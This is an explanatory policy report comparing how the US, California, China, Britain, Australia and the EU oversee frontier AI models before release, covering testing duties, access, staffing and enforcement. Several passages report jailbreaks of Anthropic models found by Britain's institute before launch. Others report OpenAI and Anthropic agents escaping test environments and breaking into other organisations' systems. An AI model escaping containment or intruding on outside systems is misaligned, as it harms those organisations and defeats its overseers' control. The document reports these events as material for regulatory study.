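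The duty ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished them. The first model known to have crossed the threshold came out in February 2025.

The Trump administration replaced compulsory reports with a voluntary arrangement, which the president created by signing executive order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under it, security agencies may see the models most capable in cyber operations. An earlier outline would have given them 90 days with each model, but the final order allows 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

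According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a developer under the scheme can first ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified set of cyber tests. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, and they can include companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can then release the model to the public at any time.

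The order works better as a way to warn defenders than as a safety review. A power company with early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws can use it to fix its own systems before attackers get the model. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) puts the cyber defence of military and other federal systems at the top of the order's aims. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

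The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could provide a model two days before its partners received it and still be within the terms of the order, although two days allows only quick automated tests. The agencies have to protect what they receive. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of misuse by insiders. These conditions should make developers more willing to take part.

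*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the hacking tests secret is reasonable, since publishing them would help developers train for them and might help attackers, but the government could still publish the procedure. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the order has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company that the government leaves out cannot tell why.

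Some developers may find the scheme hard to refuse. TechTarget notes that it is not yet clear whether it will be voluntary in practice for companies that hold or want federal contracts. The government also has other ways to control a model's distribution. Earlier in 2026, it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

### The September accord and its deadlines

Six companies made further promises to the White House at the end of September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The accord gave no dates. In December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will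 hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of these promises concerns the release of a particular model. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December and release a new model on 2 January, before the auditor had looked at anything, without breaking any of them. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in financial auditing, although financial auditors at least work to public standards and answer to a regulator.

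The accord could still prepare companies for a legal duty. After a year inside a developer, an auditor will know which records exist and which tests the company runs, and a later law could require the auditor to report to CAISI before each release. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). The task force has already taken a small step toward this. On 9 October it said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. However, developers would file these reports after the harm had occurred, and possibly after the model's release.

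### Proposals for a compulsory federal review

Order 14409 cannot be used to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, according to a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The clause restrains the agencies that carry out the order, but Congress could still require a review by passing a law.

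The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the largest models to take part in an evaluation programme at the US Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that look after the country's nuclear weapons. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. This would be a demonstration duty, because developers would have to cooperate with the evaluation before release but would not need a favourable result. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

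A milder option in the American debate is to make evaluation by CAISI compulsory without letting CAISI block a release. CAISI already tests models under voluntary agreements, so the main change would be that developers could no longer decline. If officials found a serious danger, they could publish the result, which would make it hard for the company to claim later that it had not known.

Such a law would need a minimum period for the tests. Without one, a developer could fully comply by delivering the model the evening before launch, and CAISI would finish testing weeks after the public had the model. A minimum of, say, 20 working days would delay every release by a known amount. The company would still decide whether to release the model, so, as with any demonstration duty, it could release one that CAISI had found dangerous. Even so, the law seems a sensible first step for a government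 that doubts its own ability to judge models.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 is among the few American laws that already apply to the release of frontier models. It requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, and to follow that framework. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This could happen, for example, if a model gave expert help with a biological weapon or carried out a serious cyberattack largely by itself.

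The developer must also publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the company's risk assessments and their results, and states how far outside evaluators took part. Because the law allows publication on the day of release, officials may learn the results at the same time as the public. The law does not prescribe any tests, so a company can limit what it must do by promising little in its framework, although the public can read the framework and compare it with those of other companies.

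After release, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the strictest rules cover, and far less for the leading developers. The law also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. The employee protections may matter more than the fines, because staff are often the only people who know that a published report leaves something out.

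SB 53 is therefore a testing duty with compulsory publicity, and it gives no official a chance to object before a release.

### China's security assessment and filing

China has the strictest review of the countries compared here. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and a filing. In practice, that includes almost every chatbot open to the Chinese public.

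The word "filing" suggests a notification duty, but the procedure that has grown up around the measures works much more like approval:

1. The company tests its own service, or hires an outside assessor to do so, against a detailed technical standard.
2. It applies to the CAC's office in its province. The application includes the assessment, the rules its staff used to label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
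3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tries out the service with accounts that the company provides.
4. The office passes the case to the CAC in Beijing, which makes its own review and can send the company back to fix problems.
5. The CAC adds the service to its public list, and the company can launch it.

Companies usually allow several months for this process. Baidu, for instance, showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to the press in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, after receiving official clearance.

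The technical standard TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, lists the 31 risks that the tests look for, in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A national standard with the same general approach replaced TC260-003 in November 2025.

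Under the 2024 document, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Human testers must ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs two sets of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of harmless questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The harmless questions must cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by building a chatbot that avoids every political topic.

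The company must also check its training data. Human reviewers examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must be free of illegal or harmful content.

The Chinese tests would be of limited use against the dangers that most concern treaty drafters. A model can answer 2,000 questions about politics and discrimination acceptably and still be able to break into a hospital's network. The questions also measure what the service says to an ordinary user, whereas Britain's institute tries to bring out everything the model can do. Filters on keywords and answers can help a service pass without changing the underlying model, and they would not protect people once the company published the model's weights.

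The measures also apply only to services for the public in China. A company that develops a model for its own use or for research does not need to file. The measures also do not clearly prevent a Chinese developer from publishing weights on a foreign platform. For example, the cyber test results published before Moonshot AI's planned release of Kimi K3's weights came from the British and American institutes.

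Still, China has a working procedure for delaying a release, which the United States and Britain lack. If China joined a treaty on frontier models, it could add cyber and biological tests to its existing filing system instead of creating a new power. Finding qualified testers would be harder. Provincial officials can judge whether an answer breaks censorship rules, but few could tell whether a model's account of a laboratory procedure would help a novice. Other governments would also have to decide how much to trust test results from an agency whose main task is controlling information.

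### Britain's institute and the argument over a law

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) recounts the meeting and notes that most governments have dedicated bodies to review the safety of drugs or cars, but not of AI. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. This is a research mission that requires knowledge of new models, and the institute received no legal power to demand or forbid anything.

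In June 2026, a peer told the House of Lords that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their public launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Some of these could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic released the model anyway, and that the institute should have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch.

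A model may still be fit for release after testers find a weakness, because the developer can fix it before launch. Testers with enough time can also get around almost every model's safeguards, so a rule that blocked any model with a known jailbreak would block almost all of them. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining weaknesses are acceptable, and in Britain only the company can make that decision.

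Ministers have kept the option of a law open but have not used it. In September, AI minister Kanishka Narayan wrote to a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). He went a little further on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, saying, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). He added that no country could deal with these challenges alone, partly because developers now distribute capable models openly.

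On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called on American and Chinese developers to let independent experts test new models before release, according to *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026). Her reason was that "Released models cannot be recalled," which is strictly true only of models with open weights. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) also describes her words as a request, so a company could agree with her and still decide how much access to give.

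The next day, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a legal duty to carry out independent testing before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* that he argued Britain might lose access to frontier models if it acted alone. He said that having rules but no one to regulate would be as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Officials also fear that the institute would lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Reynolds added that it is "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to a Press Association report by Corbett (2026), *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

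Reynolds is right about foreign models. British law cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights on a server in another country, and can do little about the people who then download them. He is also right that companies can more easily withdraw voluntary access from a government that has just become a regulator.

His argument is weaker for the large American companies, which want British customers. The MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. If a law made testing a condition of sale, a developer that refused would lose those customers, and most companies would probably accept a short test to keep a large market. Their models might reach Britain a few weeks later than other countries, but that would do much less harm than losing them altogether. Britain also lost early access in September 2026 even though it had passed no such law.

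How much a law would put at risk depends on what it required. If companies needed approval to release a model, British officials could hold a product back for months, and some companies might well stay away. A law that gave the institute four weeks to test a model, but let the company release it afterward whatever the results, would threaten their business much less. Reynolds's objection, as reported, does not distinguish between the two. For now, the government is pursuing the Manchester Compact instead of a law.

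### Australia's move towards legislation

In September 2024 Australia's industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which would also have applied to advanced general-purpose models. The fourth would have required developers to test a model before release and monitor it afterwards. The tenth called for conformity assessments, in which a developer, an outside body or the government itself checks that a product meets the rules. In December 2025 the government set this approach aside in its National AI Plan, choosing instead to rely on existing laws such as those on privacy and consumer protection. It also announced A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute, which was to advise regulators and test models but not be a regulator itself.

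The government now proposes an AI standards law, which can work at any of the four levels, from testing to approval. A developer's obligations will depend on whether the standards bind the developer of a model or only the businesses that use it, whether an official sees the evidence, and whether the official sees it before release. Australia's medicines regulator already runs both a notification scheme and an approval scheme, which would give the drafters a local precedent for treating new and poorly understood systems more strictly than familiar ones.

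Australia depends on foreign developers more than Britain does, since it has no institute of comparable size to offer them in exchange for access. Developers would more easily accept a standard that matched one in a larger market, because they could reuse the same tests.

### Staff and money compared with the number of releases

Legal powers would achieve little without people to use them. Britain's institute has over a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan, and Stan reports that Bloomberg considers it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Metreweli put its funding at 0.004% of global spending on AI, or about £80 million a year out of more than £2 trillion, by the figures in AiSeek's *MI6 chief warns of AI-driven threats as Russian deaths pass 600,000* (2026). The comparison is slightly unfair because most of the global spending buys chips and buildings, and an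 evaluator needs far fewer of them. The number of models the staff can examine is a better measure.

Suppose a thorough assessment takes ten specialists four weeks, or 40 weeks of work in total. A hundred specialists who each work 44 weeks a year provide 4,400 weeks of work, enough for 110 assessments if they do nothing else. But they also have to invent new tests, study safeguards and advise ministers. If those tasks take half their time, they can complete 55 assessments a year.

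OpenAI and Anthropic released at least four models in September 2026: GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, then Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the 22nd. September may have been unusually busy, but at that rate the two companies would release 48 models a year. Reviewing them would take nearly all of the institute's time, leaving little for models from Google, Meta or China. Three models due on the same day, as on 22 September, would also need 30 specialists in the same four weeks, and the institute's few experts in biology or cyber operations would have to work on all three at once.

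The need for new tests will not shrink either. Two OpenAI models recently broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin.

CAISI has had much less money. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with equipment and overheads, that pays for 40 people. Cyber specialists at the NSA and nuclear specialists at the Department of Energy can help. But if a law made CAISI's evaluation compulsory and its budget stayed at the 2024 level, it would have to choose between superficial tests and long queues, and developers would blame it for the queues.

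China's system handles many more products. The CAC had listed 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. It can work this fast because companies run most of the tests themselves, provincial offices share the first review, and officials check answers to set questions. British specialists, by contrast, spend weeks trying to make one model do something its developer did not expect. A treaty that required testing this thorough for as many products as China reviews would need thousands of evaluators, and there may not be that many qualified people in the world.

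Narayan compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors to cover thousands of mills. They could visit only a fraction of the mills, but they had legal powers when they got there. The institute has a larger and more skilled staff, but it needs developers' permission to test their models. A government short of evaluators can reserve thorough testing for models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors, give the rest quick checks, and share the work with its allies.

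### Who gets to see a model first

Sharing ought to be easy for Britain and the United States, whose institutes have tested models together since 2024. Two institutes with different strengths can divide the tests and catch each other's mistakes, and the developer can answer most questions just once. This works only if both institutes have the model at about the same time.

In September 2026 the White House broke that condition by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. According to Stan, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and that the request applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

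Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model. It made the model available only to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the government to widen access. Kelly reports that Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that the company had declined to submit.

The request is consistent with order 14409, which gives the American government 30 days with a model before "other trusted partners" receive it. If the British institute counts as one of those partners, it has to wait until the 30 days end. The delay matters because launch dates rarely move. Suppose a developer finishes a model 42 days before its planned launch. If the Americans take 30 days and the British follow, the British have 12 days left, which is enough for quick tests but not for the slower work on serious cases. If both start on the first day, they each have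 the full 42 days.

The American position is defensible, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous to those who have not yet repaired theirs, and each additional organisation with early access is another place the model could be stolen from. But the same argument applies to Britain, whose hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones and also need time to repair it. If each government insisted on going first with its own companies' models, countries without frontier developers would always come last, however good their testers were.

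The Trump administration withdrew the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times. American developers can again give Britain early access if they choose. But the US government could make another request just as suddenly, and the companies would have the same reasons to comply. A British law could not fully solve this. It could forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but it could not make the company hand over a model that its own government had told it to withhold.

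The two governments could solve this with a short agreement. Each would promise not to stop its developers from giving models to the other's institute, and both would begin testing on the same day. Each could keep its most sensitive results private, such as newly found flaws in military systems. The same terms would be much harder to agree with China, because American officials would be giving a rival early access to a powerful hacking tool. The American and Chinese governments will probably have to rely on what the other side's developers publish and on tests they can run after release.

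## What the EU AI Act requires before a model reaches the market

Unlike the British and American institutes, the European Commission can legally demand access to a frontier model and test it. This power comes from the EU AI Act, which has two sets of rules that apply before a product goes on sale. One covers *high-risk AI systems*, which the Act defines by their use, such as selecting job applicants. The other covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. If a company builds a recruitment program on GPT-6 Astra, the company is responsible for the program under the first set of rules, and OpenAI for the model under the second.

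Developers of frontier models must test them, reduce the risks and answer to the European Commission, but they can release a model without the Commission's approval. Some high-risk systems, by contrast, need an outside body's approval before they can be sold.

### Conformity assessment for high-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act for either of two reasons. The first is that its use appears in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, credit and policing. The second is that the system is part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that already needs an outside check under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I.

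Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) must complete a *conformity assessment*. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43 determines who carries it out.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
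|---|---|---|
| A program that ranks job applicants (Annex III) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition (Annex III) | An outside body, unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a medical device (Annex I) | Whoever the medical device law requires, usually an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system. It reviews its quality controls and technical documents, signs a declaration that the system complies, and registers the system in an EU database. An authority can ask for the documents, but no outsider has to read them before the first sale. The recruitment program is therefore subject to a testing duty and a simple notification duty.

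The rules are stricter for face recognition and other biometric systems. A provider that has not fully applied the official standards needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has authorised to make these assessments. If the notified body refuses, the provider cannot sell the system. The AI Act can therefore require approval for a face scanner but not for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

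The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of these rules in July 2026. It clarifies that a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains AI. If the product's own safety law allows the manufacturer to rely on technical standards instead, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it also applies standards covering the AI requirements. The Commission becomes responsible for outside assessments of the systems it supervises directly, which can include products that OpenAI builds on its own models.

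The amendment also postponed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for Annex I products by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028, because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to oversee the assessments were late. A type of system already on sale when the rules begin will not need an assessment until its design changes significantly. Selling a single copy is enough, so a company with a nearly finished recruitment program in November 2027 would have a good reason to sell one before the rules begin.

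### Five duties for the most capable models

The Act does not require a conformity assessment for general-purpose models. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires their providers to document how they trained and tested a model, including the test results. Providers must give this documentation on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free licence is exempt, unless it is a systemic-risk model.

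Developers of systemic-risk models have five further duties under the Act, which presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notification first.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. A 90-day training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP passes the 10²⁵ threshold a ninth of the way through, on day 10, so the notice is due by day 24 at the latest. Developers plan their computation in advance, so the notice will usually be due earlier. The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before its release. The notice only has to show that the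 model meets the condition, so it need not contain test results.

Article 55 contains the other four duties. The developer must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Because there is no complete set of standard protocols for frontier models, the developer has much freedom in choosing its tests.

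The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise from developing, selling or using the model. It must track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the equipment it runs on against attack.

Article 55 does not say when the developer must finish its evaluation or send the results to anyone. The developer records the results in the documentation required by Article 53, which the AI Office receives if it asks. Taken alone, the Act therefore requires testing and early notification, but officials must ask for the evidence if they want it before release.

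### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these short duties into a procedure. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the AI Office, and signing is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic-risk models and requires signatories to always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and people losing control of a model.

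A signatory writes a *safety framework* like those companies promised in Seoul, and agrees to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. For each model, it then writes a model report for the AI Office, giving its test results, safeguards and reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A good report would come close to a safety case, because it has to justify the release as well as give test results.

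| Step | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Complete the safety framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release |
| Send the framework to the AI Office | Within five business days of completing it |
| Send the model report | By the day of release |
| Send the full report after an interim one | Up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith |
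| Update the report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions |

The AI Office receives the evidence about a particular model last, after the framework, which describes a company's general method and which officials may already have from an earlier model. If a company releases a new model on Monday 1 March 2027 and uses the whole extension, its full report is due on Monday 22 March, three weeks after the public gets the model. Until then, officials will have only an interim report on it.

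Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. The Code allows a company to skip this in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the company searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. The second exception is realistic because few organisations can do this work, but the company makes the first judgement about who is suitable.

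The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. An initial report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code of Practice by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

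A company that has not signed the Code has the same legal duties as one that has. Under Article 55, it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the differences, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. Meta could, for example, show that its own tests cover the same four dangers just as thoroughly. But it has not promised to deliver a model report by the day of release, so the AI Office may have to ask for one.

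Signing the Code does not prove compliance either. A company can use the Code to show how it complies, but officials can still find that its tests were too weak. The European Parliament and Council describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and note that they give no presumption of conformity. A European technical standard would give one, so the Commission would have to treat a company that followed it as compliant unless evidence showed otherwise. The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU through a formal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

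### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. Officials can ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record what they test. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it considers whether they have had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months.

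If the Commission is dissatisfied, Article 93 lets it request that a developer comply with its duties or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also request specific safeguards. It can fine a developer that refuses. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

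Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. She added that being based in the United States does not protect a company.

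The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission can impose a fine. The Commission can do so up to five years after the violation ended, so a company that hid a bad test result in 2027 could still be fined in 2032.

### Why a developer can release without permission

None of these powers makes an ordinary release depend on the Commission's consent. A signatory that sends its model report to the AI Office on the morning of 1 March can release the model that afternoon and still meet the Code's deadline. If officials spend the next week reading the report and find the biology tests unconvincing, they can ask questions, demand access, run their own tests and eventually get the model restricted, but people in the EU can use the model in the meantime. In China, the company would have to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

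A signatory must therefore show officials its evidence, but this duty is weak because it can do so an hour before release. If it uses the extension, officials see most of the evidence after release. The early notification helps only if officials use the intervening months to ask for test results, and they would have to know enough about the model to ask useful questions.

The European Commission claims one power to block a model's release. Article 5 of its implementing regulation provides for urgent interim measures, including an order to keep a model off the market. To use these measures, the Commission must see a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and must have initial evidence that the developer has infringed the Act.

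This is much narrower than an approval requirement, because officials must find a probable infringement before they can act, and an unclear test result would rarely be enough. A developer might also argue in court that the Commission cannot use a procedural regulation to give itself a power that the Act does not mention. Even so, the possibility of such action gives companies a reason to answer the AI Office's questions before launch.

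### Enforcement so far

In early September 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Some developers did not receive one because officials had already been in close contact with them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission asked companies how they protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release.

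OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October, the Act's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). The panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a systemic risk, and such an alert is one of the grounds for evaluating a model.

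The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings is a step towards a possible fine, but the Commission can close them without imposing one.

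In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report that the Act required. The reporting duty had applied since August 2025, but in May the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching it.

The AI Office's evaluation unit also had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). At the rate estimated for Britain's institute, 36 people could complete about 39 thorough assessments a year if they did nothing else. That is too few even for the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the unit will have to read most model reports without testing the models.

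### Whether the research exemption covers a test that escapes

The planned investigations depend on whether the Act applies to the tests in which the breaches happened. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 3(63) also excludes models used for such work from the definition of a general-purpose model.

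Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover either company's tests. OpenAI's position looks particularly strong, because the model that mainly caused its breach was a prototype it never intended to release. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product goes on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

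The Commission takes a much wider view. It told Soares that developers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The reference to development would mean very little if no duties applied before release.

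The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. Hugging Face's servers were real systems, but the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which seems to describe a planned trial rather than an accident.

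The Commission's case seems strongest for a model that the company already sells in the EU or later releases there. The company must then carry out a risk assessment that covers the model's development, and officials can ask why it missed the danger of an escape. A prototype that never reaches the market is much harder to bring under the Act, but officials could examine the company's procedures instead. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell systemic-risk models in the EU and have signed the Code, so the Commission can ask whether their safety frameworks deal properly with dangerous tests. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources made a similar point, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

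The outcome will also affect what officials can see before a release. The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen had said access would become mandatory in August. That requirement is clear for a model on sale in the EU. If the exemption covers everything before a model goes on sale, a developer could refuse to let officials test it until launch day, when it would be too late to prevent the release.

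The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Models used for purely internal processes are exempt, unless they are systemic-risk models. A developer that used a systemic-risk model to run its Paris office might therefore have the full set of duties without selling anything. But the Act's definition of "putting into service" refers to use in the EU, so a model that staff use only in San Francisco would probably fall outside it.

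MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts have begun to ask whether the Act needs updating. A short amendment could resolve the question by applying Article 55 to every frontier model from the start of its training if the developer already sells a systemic-risk model in the EU. This would cover the prototype involved in OpenAI's breach but not university research.

### Too weak without approval, or too heavy for developers

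Critics who want stronger rules object that the Commission mostly acts after something has gone wrong. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that restricting a model's sale is one of the Act's strongest tools, but that a company can respond by shutting down one model and using another. He wants regulators to set out in advance what they might demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed a safety problem. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, has written that information requests alone will not enforce the Act.

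The Commission replies that it already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, broadly agrees that it has the powers, but argues that the AI Office now needs the political backing, money and expertise to use them. The evaluation unit's small size is evidence for his view, and an approval requirement would make the staff shortage worse.

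Changing the deadline would do more good for less money. If the Code required developers to submit the model report 20 business days before release, the AI Office would have time to question them and, in an extreme case, prepare an interim order. Companies would object to the delay, but they could shorten it by reporting on a nearly final version.

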